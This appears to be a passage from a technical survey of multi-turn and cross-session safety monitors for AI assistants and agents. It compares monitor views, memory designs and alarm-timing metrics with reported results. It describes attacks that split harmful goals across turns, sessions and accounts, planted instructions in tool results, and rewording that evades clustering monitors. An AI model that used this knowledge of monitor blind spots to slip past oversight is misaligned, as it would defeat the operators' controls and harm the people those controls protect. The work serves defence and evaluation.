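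This argument assumes that the monitor's task is to stop harmful replies. If the task were only to infer the user's intent, a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the candidate response. The choice is also less stark when the assistant is predictable. If the assistant answered nine of the ten conversations in general terms, a monitor that passed all ten would be wrong only once. A monitor that can advise the assistant, such as TrajSafe, can also ask for a general answer in every case.

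Shen and colleagues' example of a harmful conversation does not illustrate the point well. A user asks about the security of cryptocurrency transactions, then about a particular safeguard, and finally how to use such mechanisms in a phishing site. TurnGate correctly blocks the third reply. A monitor that reads only user messages blocks one turn too early, apparently because the second question mentions phishing, and a monitor with the full context blocks nothing. But the user openly states the harmful purpose in the third message, so a monitor could recognise it without seeing the reply.

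### Does the reply help an untrained monitor?

Shen and colleagues compared several monitors built by prompting an existing language model, without further training. One reads only the user's messages, and another reads the whole dialogue and the candidate response. Their argument suggests the second should do better, but the first did better in most of the results.

The two middle columns below come from the published miss rates and the shares of benign conversations that the monitor let through. The harmful test conversations end at the closure turn, where the reply would complete what the harmful goal requires, so no block is too late, though it may be early. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of benign conversations that the monitor lets through and a score on harmful conversations that gives full credit for a block at the closure turn and partial credit for an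 earlier one.

| Model and view | Harmful conversations blocked | Benign conversations blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 58.8% | 35.2% | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.2, full context and reply | 21.3% | 17.4% | 0.288 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, user messages only | 53.2% | 29.8% | 0.506 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, full context and reply | 28.1% | 19.1% | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-4B, user messages only | 16.9% | 10.2% | 0.216 |
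| Qwen3-4B, full context and reply | 29.2% | 24.7% | 0.330 |

With the full context, GPT-5.2 blocked harmful conversations only about 4 points more often than benign ones. With only the user's messages, the gap was about 24 points, but it also blocked twice as many benign conversations. The small Qwen3-4B had a higher F1 score with the full context, largely because it blocked more conversations of both kinds. Its gap was small either way, at about 4 points with the full context and 7 with only the user's messages.

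The full context contains at least as much information as the user messages alone, so the explanation must lie in how the models used it. The difference in instructions is a likely cause. The monitor that read only user messages had to judge whether the tasks, taken together, had a malicious purpose, while the monitor with the full context had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. A reply that supplies the last harmless-looking piece of a harmful plan may not count as harmful content by itself, so the second monitor could reasonably answer "no" even at the closure turn. Because the view and the question changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

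Results can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions and on the model. A third set of instructions has the model describe the user's intention, then classify that description as harmful or benign. With these instructions, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.416, between its two other results, while GPT-OSS-120B blocked 97.7% of the benign conversations. It's unclear exactly what input this monitor received. Shen and colleagues write that the input excluded the assistant's responses, but the instructions in their appendix include the earlier responses and omit only the candidate response.

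Training improves detection. TurnGate, a Qwen3-4B trained on the full context, has a catch rate about 66 points higher than its false alarm rate, so the full context contained evidence that the untrained models failed to use. The central argument for response-aware monitoring is sound in principle, but Shen and colleagues' experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading the assistant's replies. Measuring that would take a monitor trained in the same way on the same conversations with the replies removed, and every monitor they trained reads the replies.

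### Guard models before and after the reply

Guo and colleagues make a closer comparison. They ran three guard models in two modes, one in which the guard runs before the assistant replies and one in which it also receives the reply. They call the first mode "prompt-only", but the guard still receives everything in the dialogue so far except the newest reply. When a guard flagged something, the system added an instruction alerting the assistant.

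In the results for GPT-oss-safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI, one type of error clearly falls as the other rises. The harm score again covers the 132 malicious conversations, and the over-refusal rate covers 146 benign ones.

| Assistant and mode | Harm score | Over-refusal | Turns flagged in malicious conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before the reply | 29.55% | 55.48% | 76.04% |
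| Llama-3.1-8B, with the reply | 37.12% | 32.19% | 54.14% |
| Qwen3-4B, before the reply | 14.39% | 62.33% | 60.28% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the reply | 19.70% | 34.93% | 24.07% |
| GPT-5-mini, before the reply | 6.06% | 53.42% | 36.80% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the reply | 11.36% | 17.12% | 5.45% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, letting the monitor read the reply led to ten more harmful conversations and 34 fewer needless refusals. This looks like a good trade in a test with nearly equal numbers of malicious and benign conversations. It looks even better for ordinary traffic, where benign users vastly outnumber malicious ones, unless the harm is so severe that even a few extra cases are unacceptable.

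The last column shows fewer alarms, although the guard had more text to read. This suggests that the guard judges the exchange as a whole, and that a harmless reply can stop it from flagging a suspicious question. If it raised an alarm whenever either the question or the reply looked harmful, the extra text should have led to more alarms. The relative drop is largest for GPT-5-mini, the assistant that rarely gave harmful answers, which supports this interpretation. With GPT-5-mini, the guard flagged only one turn in eighteen and lowered the harm score from 14.39% without a monitor to 11.36%, a difference of four conversations.

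The other two guards, both from Meta, behaved differently. Llama Guard 3 allowed less harm when it read the reply, most visibly on Llama-3.1-8B, where the harm score fell from 61.36% to 53.03% and over-refusal rose by about one point. Reading the reply made little difference to Llama Guard 4 on the two weaker assistants. On GPT-5-mini, it cut over-refusal from 34.93% to 17.81% but allowed four more harmful conversations. How much the reply helps therefore depends on how the guard uses it and on what the assistant tends to write.

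Guo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents. GPT-oss-safeguard again allowed more harm when it read the reply than when it didn't (44.23% versus 32.69% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 21.15% versus 15.38% on Qwen3-4B). They report no over-refusal rates for this test, so it doesn't show whether reading the reply also reduced over-refusal.

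### One message or the whole history

Pramod and colleagues made the broadest comparison of views, testing 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen prompt a general language model, and three use guard models. The test conversations involve agents and include both split-up requests and planted instructions. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages, simulated the tools and served as the main monitor, so the team repeated the full set of prompts with Qwen3.6.

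Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example with three transcripts, no monitor could have an AUC above 0.63.

A monitor can rank conversations almost perfectly and still raise far too many alarms. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful conversations and made a copy of each in which the agent refuses at the decisive step. One monitor scored the harmful step above the refusal in 561 pairs and tied the two in the other 21. Counting each tie as half gives 571.5 out of 582, or 0.982. Yet at its chosen threshold, the same monitor raised an alarm in 79% of the copies that ended in a refusal, because earlier messages had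 already triggered it.

The table gives the AUC of six configurations with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Full history | the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Full history | the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
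| Quotations from the history | how suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool results | whether the goal is harmful | 0.945 | 0.511 |
| The same, plus the agent's messages | the agent's latest action | 0.911 | 0.852 |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of history, since both monitors judge the agent's action at each of its messages and only the second is shown what came before. On split-up requests, history raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.952. With false alarms in at most 10% of benign conversations, the share of harmful conversations that the monitor missed fell from about 22% to 6%. History also helped when the monitor judged the intent of the tasks. With all nine models that ran both, that version had a higher AUC on split-up requests than the single-message monitor, by 0.033 to 0.089.

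An AUC of 0.904 is surprisingly high for a monitor without any memory, given that the user has split the goal up to make each step look innocent. The likely reason is that many steps are harmful in themselves, which a monitor can recognise from a single message. Claude Opus 5 labelled the 1,164 harmful conversations and found that in 1,059 of them the agent committed at least once to something harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission. History should matter more for a chat assistant that only gives information, if each answer is acceptable and only the combination is harmful.

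The fourth row shows that a model can sometimes score a conversation without most of its history. In one call, the model reads the full text and copies out at least five relevant quotations. In a second call, it scores the conversation from those quotations and the user's first message. With Gemma 4, this method matched the monitor that judged actions from the full text. With Qwen3.6, it scored 0.919 on split-up requests, compared with 0.962 for the full text, so the selection probably discarded some useful evidence.

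### When the danger arrives through a tool

For planted instructions, what the monitor is asked to judge matters more than what it sees, as the second and third rows of the table show. The monitor that judged actions from the full history caught 99.7% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the benign ones. By the limit on error, the distance between the two kinds of conversation in that view must be at least about 0.9. The full history therefore contained the evidence needed to tell them apart, but the monitor that judged intent from the same history failed to use it.

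Much of this failure comes from how the monitors compute an overall score. A conversation's score is the highest score it receives at any message. The monitor that judges intent also scores tool results, so it reacts to the planted instruction as soon as it appears. Benign conversations contain that instruction too, and because the agent has not yet responded, nothing distinguishes them from harmful ones at that point. If the agent then ignores the instruction, the conversation's score does not fall. With Gemma 4, 63% of the benign conversations received the maximum score, so any threshold that could trigger an alarm also triggered false alarms in at least 63% of them.

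Larger models were no better at judging intent on planted instructions. Pramod and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The AUC of the monitor that judged intent stayed between 0.58 and 0.71 and was highest for the smallest model. The AUC of the monitor that judged actions rose from 0.81 to 0.98 over the same range of sizes.

The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret because the monitors differ in both what they read and what they are asked. The first never reads the agent's messages, so it can learn what the agent did only from later tool results. Adding the agent's messages and asking about its latest action raised the AUC from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. Pramod and colleagues treat this pair as an approximate test of the question's effect, but either change could account for some of the gain. The pair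 in which both monitors read the same full history is stronger evidence that the question matters.

Guard models, which received the whole transcript including the tool results, fell in between. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.913 on an easier set of split-up requests but 0.803 on planted instructions, and Qwen3Guard's score dropped from 0.897 to 0.634 between the same two tests. Neither model has a category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's list of rules raised its score on split-up requests by 0.015 and did not change its score on planted instructions.

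Refusals cause a similar confusion. If an agent declines a task because the pattern looks like fraud, its refusal is further evidence that the user may be planning fraud. Monitors that judged intent gave such refusals average scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with nine of the ten models tested. Monitors that judged actions almost never flagged the refusal itself, except with the smallest model.

Whether these alarms are mistakes depends on what the operator wants to find. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as false if the agent never acted on the harmful request or instruction. But an operator trying to trace the source of planted instructions, or to identify users who keep asking for help with fraud, would want some of these alarms.

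## Keeping track of evidence across turns, sessions and accounts

The simplest way for a monitor to use history is to reread the whole transcript at every turn. Alternatively, the monitor can carry forward a compact memory, either a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to update or a few running scores that a person can inspect. A compact memory can take less compute and can be kept after the conversation ends, but the monitor can't recover anything the memory left out.

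### Rereading the transcript

Rereading the whole conversation works very well when it is short. Mishra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complete eight-turn conversations, and it scored every harmful one above every benign one. They treat this as an upper bound on performance and not as a practical monitor, because each reading takes one to three seconds and sends the user's text to another company. They also object to the cost, but that objection is weaker, since reading a million conversations once would cost around $300, at about $0.0003 each. A monitor that has to step in mid-conversation would cost more because it must read each conversation several times.

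Long transcripts are a more serious problem. *LongGuard* (2026) tests 15 guard models on texts padded with harmless material to lengths between about 250 and 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). WildGuard caught 86% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length, 14% at 4,000 tokens and 0.09% at 32,000. GPT-oss-safeguard's detection rate fell much less, from 84% to 69%. Padding may exaggerate the problem, because the early turns of a real conversation are often relevant to the later ones.

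*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a similar split among seven monitors that read agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Average accuracy fell smoothly with length, but two monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short transcripts gave no sign of this drop, so operators have to test a monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read in use.

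A monitor can also read only the most recent turns. In tests in *DeepContext*, four language models did at least as well with the last five turns as with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1, the harmonic mean of its catch rate and the share of its alarms that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Pramod and colleagues found that the full history helped, but they compared it with a single message. Both results make sense if most of the useful evidence is in the last few turns. A fixed window still fails when a user spreads a goal over more turns than it holds.

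### A learned memory

DeepContext replaces the transcript with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. When a user message arrives, a small language model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network for sequences, then updates the state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old state and h̃ₜ is a proposed new one, computed from the old state and the embedding. The gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the proposal to adopt, separately for each of the 2,048 numbers. If a gate stays at 0.1 for ten irrelevant turns, about 35% of an early value remains; at 0.01, about 90% does. The network learns from its training data when to keep old values and when to overwrite them.

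A classifier then takes both the state and the newest embedding as input, so a blatant request can trigger an alarm even if the state has barely changed. The description suggests that only the user's messages enter the network, in which case it would miss what the assistant reveals.

The training set contains 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. Training multiplies the usual penalty for an error by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A conversation with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its normal weight and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so borderline cases dominate training.

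DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84 on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations. It detected 83% of the attacks, after 4.24 turns on average, and its published precision implies a false alarm rate of about 3.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian detected 57% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for Qwen3Guard. The computation it needs per turn does not grow as the conversation gets longer, because its state has a fixed size.

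It's less clear that the memory explains DeepContext's results, because the comparison includes no version without its recurrent state. Three of the datasets used to build the test also supplied different examples for DeepContext's training. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations a median of four, so a network with a memory could improve its score just by tracking length. The developers work at Highflame, which has a commercial interest in the result, and the full training set is proprietary.

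### Running scores

Mishra and colleagues keep three scores that an operator can read directly. The first measures drift from the opening topic:

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

In this formula, e₀ is the embedding of the user's initial purpose, and eₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. S₁ is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

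Another score measures how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place k:

S₂(t) = Σ wₖ × aₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ

Here aₖ is the share of k's listed attributes, such as employer, location and schedule, that have been disclosed so far. The weight wₖ is the sum of the disclosed attributes' sensitivities, which range from 0.05 for a public attribute to 0.35 for a restricted one, and wₖᵐᵃˣ is its highest possible value. Suppose one person has six equally sensitive attributes. Disclosing three gives a score of 0.125, and disclosing five gives 0.58. The score rises steeply towards the end because a nearly complete profile is far more useful for finding someone than a few facts.

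The last score measures growing compliance:

S₃(t) = −(slope of the refusals over the last few turns)

Each turn counts as 1 if the assistant refused or hedged and 0 if it complied. (One sentence in the paper reverses this coding, which would make the score fall as compliance grew.) If the assistant refuses three times and then complies three times, the slope is about −0.26 and S₃ is +0.26. But if a user's questions are so innocent that the assistant never refuses or hedges, the slope is zero and S₃ contributes no evidence.

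The combined score is a weighted sum:

CRA(t) = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and κ controls how sharply its output changes. Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net, a small recurrent network of about 52,000 parameters that receives the three scores at each turn. The table shows their results on 240 test conversations of equal length. The last column gives the false alarm rate at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful conversations in separate validation data.

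| Method | AUC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, rereading everything | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum had an AUC of 0.985 when users split up a request and 1.000 when they wore down the assistant's refusals, but only 0.159 when they gathered facts about a person, which is far worse than guessing. Mishra and colleagues blame the disclosure score, because the benign conversations discussed famous people such as Marie Curie and contained many recognisable names. Their own tests point more strongly to the drift score, since removing it raised the AUC on these conversations to 0.678, while removing the disclosure score lowered it to 0. Drift may be misleading here because a harmless chat about a scientist's life can wander a long way, while someone compiling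 a profile has good reason to stay on topic.

CRA-Net's advantage comes partly from learning better weights and partly from extra inputs: the length of each reply, the turn number and a harm score from an existing single-turn filter. It also depends heavily on familiar data. When a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations, the AUC of a retrained CRA-Net fell to 0.829. When Mishra and colleagues left one type of attack out of the original training data, the AUC on that type was 0.447 for split-up requests and 0 for fact-gathering, though it stayed at 1.000 for worn-down refusals. On attacks written by people, CRA-Net ranked conversations well, with an AUC of 0.919, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks at the threshold carried over from synthetic data.

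Running scores save computing time only if the program updates them from the new turn alone. The program that computed the three scores recalculated them from the growing text, so its time per turn rose from 73 milliseconds in an eight-turn conversation to 1,743 in a 128-turn one. By comparison, a small Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to read an entire eight-turn transcript.

### A memory for each account

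All these memories start empty when the user opens a new conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this separation helps an attacker. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful objectives in a single message, over several turns, or in separate sessions. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of single-message runs, 26% of multi-turn runs and 37.4% of runs split across sessions. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise.

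*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for monitors that follow an account across sessions. It starts from 50 biology questions that strong models with safety training refuse and weak models get wrong. An attacker's weak model breaks each question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to the strong model and combines the answers. For comparison, benign users send parts of questions that models don't refuse. Looking at one message at a time, Llama Guard 3 barely separated the two, with an AUC of 0.60. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

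Brown and colleagues score every message in an account's history and keep the 30 most suspicious in a buffer, with the most suspicious first. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the user. If four messages in a history of 400 are harmful, the buffer contains all four provided that each ranks in the top 30. A monitor that reads only the account's last 30 messages can miss them, because an attacker can send many harmless messages between harmful ones. If one message in 100 is harmful, there is a 74% chance that the last 30 include no harmful messages.

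With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can connect the pieces of evidence. Even with the buffer, only 13% to 19% of alarms were correct at a catch rate of 90%. (The published table labels the share of alarms that were false as the false positive rate, a term that normally means the share of benign users flagged.) Strangely, precision hardly changed when harmful messages fell from one in 10 to one in 4,000. At one in 4,000, most attackers with 400 messages would not yet have sent anything harmful. Unless the table covers much longer histories, the steady precision may reflect the mix of users in the test more than detection.

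The buffer also relies on harmful pieces looking at least somewhat more suspicious than ordinary messages. Isak and Dressman argue against relying on this, because a login page or a piece of code for sending email may become incriminating only when combined with something the user obtains weeks later. They keep a checklist of capabilities for each account. Each item is a bit that switches from 0 to 1 when a session produces that item and never switches back. The monitor raises an alarm once the account holds a set fraction of the items that a known attack requires. Harmless sessions can't dilute this record, and repeated items don't change it.

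Experts have to write the checklist in advance, so it can't cover attacks they didn't think of. Items also stay marked permanently, so a web developer who has used the assistant for years could gradually match most of the items on a list without any harmful plan.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

Someone who opens a new account gets a new buffer and a blank checklist. The online monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* therefore looks for related requests from any account. It handles each request as follows:

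1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
3. The program compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, a group of similar earlier requests. The request joins the closest cluster, whose centre shifts slightly towards it, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
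4. The cluster stores the text and its score, without duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a second monitor reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and three accounts send related requests with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. None would be alarming alone, but their sum of 1.5 triggers the second monitor. In the experiments, both monitors were GPT-4.1 mini, so the second one did better because it had more evidence. An operator could also use a stronger model for the second monitor.

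Grouping 100,000 stored conversations into 1,000 clusters reduces the comparisons the program makes for each request from 100,000 to 1,000. For about 99% of requests, the response time stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone. The rest take longer because they wait for the second monitor. The standard monitor itself calls a language model once for every request, so an operator who currently has no monitor would notice the added delay.

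For the test, a supervising model split cybersecurity exercises into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and gave them to separate agents. The experimenters hid these conversations among benign ones. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
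| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at a lower threshold, with a time to detection of 25.4 harmful steps. A standard monitor caught 68.3%, with a time to detection of 37.2 steps. These times appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe the slowest cases. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so the reduction of about 30% in detection time partly reflects fewer misses rather than faster alarms. One refusal doesn't end a campaign if the attacker can continue from another account.

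The advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large, according to the paper's abstract. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false alarm rates differ between the two levels of traffic, but there is good reason to expect it. With more benign traffic, clusters contain more harmless requests that look slightly suspicious, which make the attacker's requests harder for the second monitor to pick out. A standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so extra benign traffic doesn't change its catch rate at a given false alarm rate. Real services probably see far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. Even in this test, a false alarm rate of 1.47% among 27,200 benign conversations means about 400 wrongful refusals.

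Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months. They found that rewording could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in the monitor's memory and cause false alarms. The developers responded by searching several nearby clusters at once and ranking the stored evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk the assistant out of its rules, because people reuse variants of the same attempt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

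### What the operator has to keep

A buffer for each account works only if the operator can tie separate sessions to the same person. Brown and colleagues note that switching accounts takes effort and may look unusual, and suggest that stronger identity or payment checks could make it harder. These checks would apply to every user, including people with good reason to ask anonymously about their health or an abusive partner. An account can also represent too many people, such as when a company sends all its customers' requests through one account. Harmless requests from different customers could then look like parts of one harmful plan.

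Clustering by content works even if the operator doesn't know who is behind an account, but it requires a shared store of many users' conversations, and this store grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The retention period limits how slow an attack the monitor can catch. If records expire after 30 days, the monitor can't connect requests made two months apart. Neither Brown and colleagues nor the online monitor's developers measured how much a shorter period would reduce detection, so operators have little basis for choosing a retention period.

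Storing evidence about users reduces privacy mostly for innocent people, because they account for nearly all of the traffic. A buffer of the most suspicious messages would keep a crime novelist's questions about poisons but not the chapters around them. A checklist of yes-or-no entries would expose less if it leaked, and the operator could delete the conversations behind it. But once those were deleted, neither a reviewer nor a user contesting a ban could check whether an entry was correct.

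When the monitor uses clusters, it may also refuse someone partly because of what strangers wrote. Security researchers are especially at risk of this because their defensive work can closely resemble an attack in progress. According to the second monitor's instructions, the policy used in the test can block this kind of legitimate work.

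## When the monitor should raise an alarm

A monitor that steps in at the first odd question stops many honest users, but one that waits until the assistant has given the decisive answer is too late to prevent anything. To train or grade a monitor on its timing, researchers must first define the right turn for it to step in, and they don't agree on which turn that is.

### The closure turn

Shen and colleagues define the right turn through a sufficiency test. The test takes a harmful goal g and the text xₜ that TurnGate reads at turn t, including the candidate response:

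Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 if xₜ contains enough information for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise

The closure turn, t*, is the first turn at which the test gives 1. If the test never gives 1, for instance because the assistant keeps refusing, t* is infinite. Shen and colleagues also set t* to infinity for every conversation with a benign goal.

The closure turn depends on the assistant's replies because the test counts what the assistant has told the user. With the same four questions, a conversation closes at turn 4 if the fourth answer gives usable details, but may close at turn 6 or never if that answer is general. Replies also influence what the user asks next.

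The test also depends on the user's goal, so two identical dialogues can have different closure turns, 4 if the user has a harmful goal and infinity if the user is curious. If a hobbyist labelled benign collects a complete and dangerous procedure, its delivery counts as harmless in the training data.

A language model judge applied the test while a program generated the conversations. Its instructions were to distinguish a refusal, an answer too vague to be useful, a partial success and a full success, and to give no credit for disclaimers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the marked turn, and Shen and colleagues verified that the dialogue was still insufficient one turn earlier. They describe the resulting labels as estimates. An expert needs fewer missing pieces than a novice, so the true closure turn varies with the person asking, and another judge model might mark a different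 turn.

### Five outcomes and their costs

Once each conversation has a closure turn, the monitor faces a stopping problem. At every turn, it either lets the conversation continue or ends it for good. Let η be the turn at which it first blocks. Shen and colleagues assign a reward u or a penalty c to each of five outcomes, and the best monitor has the highest average value.

| Closure turn | What the monitor does | Value |
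|---|---|---|
| None (t* = ∞) | never blocks | +u_ben |
| None (t* = ∞) | blocks at any turn | −c_fp |
| t* | blocks at t* | +u_hit |
| t* | blocks before t* | −c_early × (1 − φ) |
| t* | blocks after t*, or never | −c_miss |

The term φ is the credit for an early block, and it lies between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues try three versions. φ₁ gives no credit, φ₂ gives η/t*, and φ₃ gives (η/t*)², which penalises very early blocks more heavily. They use the same credits to grade monitors on harmful conversations, with full marks for a block at closure and none for a miss. For a six-turn conversation that closes at turn 5, the marks are:

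| First block | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Turn 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Turn 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Turn 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Turn 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn 6 or never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under φ₁, a block at turn 4 scores as low as no block at all, although only the block keeps the harmful answer from the user. The choice between φ₁ and φ₂ makes a large difference to published results. TurnGate scores 0.414 on harmful conversations under φ₁ and 0.602 under φ₂. The costs can still separate a block at turn 4 from no block if c_miss is larger than c_early. Shen and colleagues also derive their training rewards from these costs.

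The costs also determine how sure a monitor should be before it blocks. Suppose it believes with probability p that the current reply would complete a harmful goal, and otherwise that the user is benign. Blocking is worth p × u_hit − (1 − p) × c_fp, and passing is worth (1 − p) × u_ben − p × c_miss. Blocking is therefore better when

p / (1 − p) > (u_ben + c_fp) / (u_hit + c_miss)

If all four values are 1, the monitor should block when p exceeds 50%. Raising the penalty for a miss to 99 lowers this threshold to about 2%. The 29% from the earlier three-message example would justify a block at the higher penalty, but not when the penalty is 1.

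### A window instead of a single turn

Pramod and colleagues accept an alarm anywhere in an interval, which they call the harm window. Because they study agents, they place it by what the agent does, using three points:

- the evidence onset, E, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful;
- the goal onset, O, is the first message in which it commits to the user's overall harmful goal;
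- the execution onset, O_exec, is the first tool call at or after O, or O itself if no tool call follows.

The harm window runs from E to O_exec. A monitor gets full credit if its first alarm falls inside the window and none if it comes earlier or later.

In one conversation of 72 messages, numbered from 0, an agent helps a user steal passwords from a company's employees. It drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, commits to passing on the stolen data at message 67, and does so with a tool call at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 14 is early because a draft has not yet harmed anyone, and one at message 71 is late.

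An interval suits agents because harm often builds up over several actions, and no single one is obviously the right place to stop. But an alarm gets the same score anywhere in the interval. In this conversation, an alarm at message 60 scores the same as one at message 25, although by then the emails have been sent and passwords collected. The interval's boundaries are also uncertain. When two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

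The window is typically ten messages long for split-up requests and two for planted instructions. For a chat assistant without tools, it could be as short as one reply. If every earlier reply was acceptable and the last one completes the harmful goal, then E, O and O_exec all fall on that last reply, which is also the closure turn.

### Whether an early block is an error

Under both definitions, a monitor can, and often does, lose credit for stopping someone who really was pursuing harm. With false alarms limited to 10% of benign conversations, most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught 78% to 96% of the harmful split-up requests but raised their first alarm inside the window in only 14% to 50%, almost always because they were early. Many of the early alarms came at preparatory steps. Of the 21 early alarms the team inspected, only one came before the conversation contained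 anything harmful. Some alarms were early by only one message, because the monitor reacted to the user's request and the window opens with the agent's answer.

Other researchers reward early alarms. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure the detection lead, c − t, where t is the turn of the first alarm and c is the compliance point. The compliance point is the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers judge the assistant's reply harmful. If the compliance point in the six-turn example is also turn 5, an alarm at turn 1 has a lead of 4, the best possible result, whereas Shen and colleagues would give it at most 0.2. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* also favors detectors that react as early as possible. Yet the monitor in *SafeDream* acts before the assistant replies, so a lead of 0 is enough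 to stop the harmful reply. A longer lead provides a margin of safety in case the monitor or the classifiers misidentify where the danger begins.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) takes a position in between, penalizing early intervention only when no risk is visible yet. It trains a monitor for agents and marks the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. Stopping the agent before the risk is visible scores −1. Between the first sign of risk and the violation, stopping scores +0.5, asking for clarification scores +1, and continuing scores −1. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, only stopping scores positively.

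An operator probably has little reason to mind if the monitor blocks a malicious user early, because that user loses only a few harmless answers. The better reason to penalise early blocks is that benign users may have sent the same messages up to that point. But Shen and colleagues' objective already penalises the monitor for every benign conversation it blocks, so if the benign data included those users, the early penalty would count the same harm twice. The early penalty is useful mainly because no dataset contains every benign user who might look suspicious.

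That justification fails when the user's intent is plain. Suppose someone opens by saying that they want to secretly read their partner's messages, and then asks what parental-control apps are. A general answer gives them nothing they could use, so a block at this point comes before closure and counts as early. But very few benign users would send that opening message, and if the monitor blocks now, the operator doesn't have to recognise the decisive turn later. An early block also leaves the user with less information, because someone stopped exactly at closure keeps every piece except the last, which they may be able to find elsewhere.

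Evidence of harmful intent is often only suggestive. In Shen and colleagues' phishing conversation, the user mentions phishing at turn 2 and asks for help with a phishing site at turn 3, the closure turn. A block at turn 2 would earn 0, 0.67 or 0.44 under the three credits. A low score is easier to justify in this case because people who defend websites also ask about phishing.

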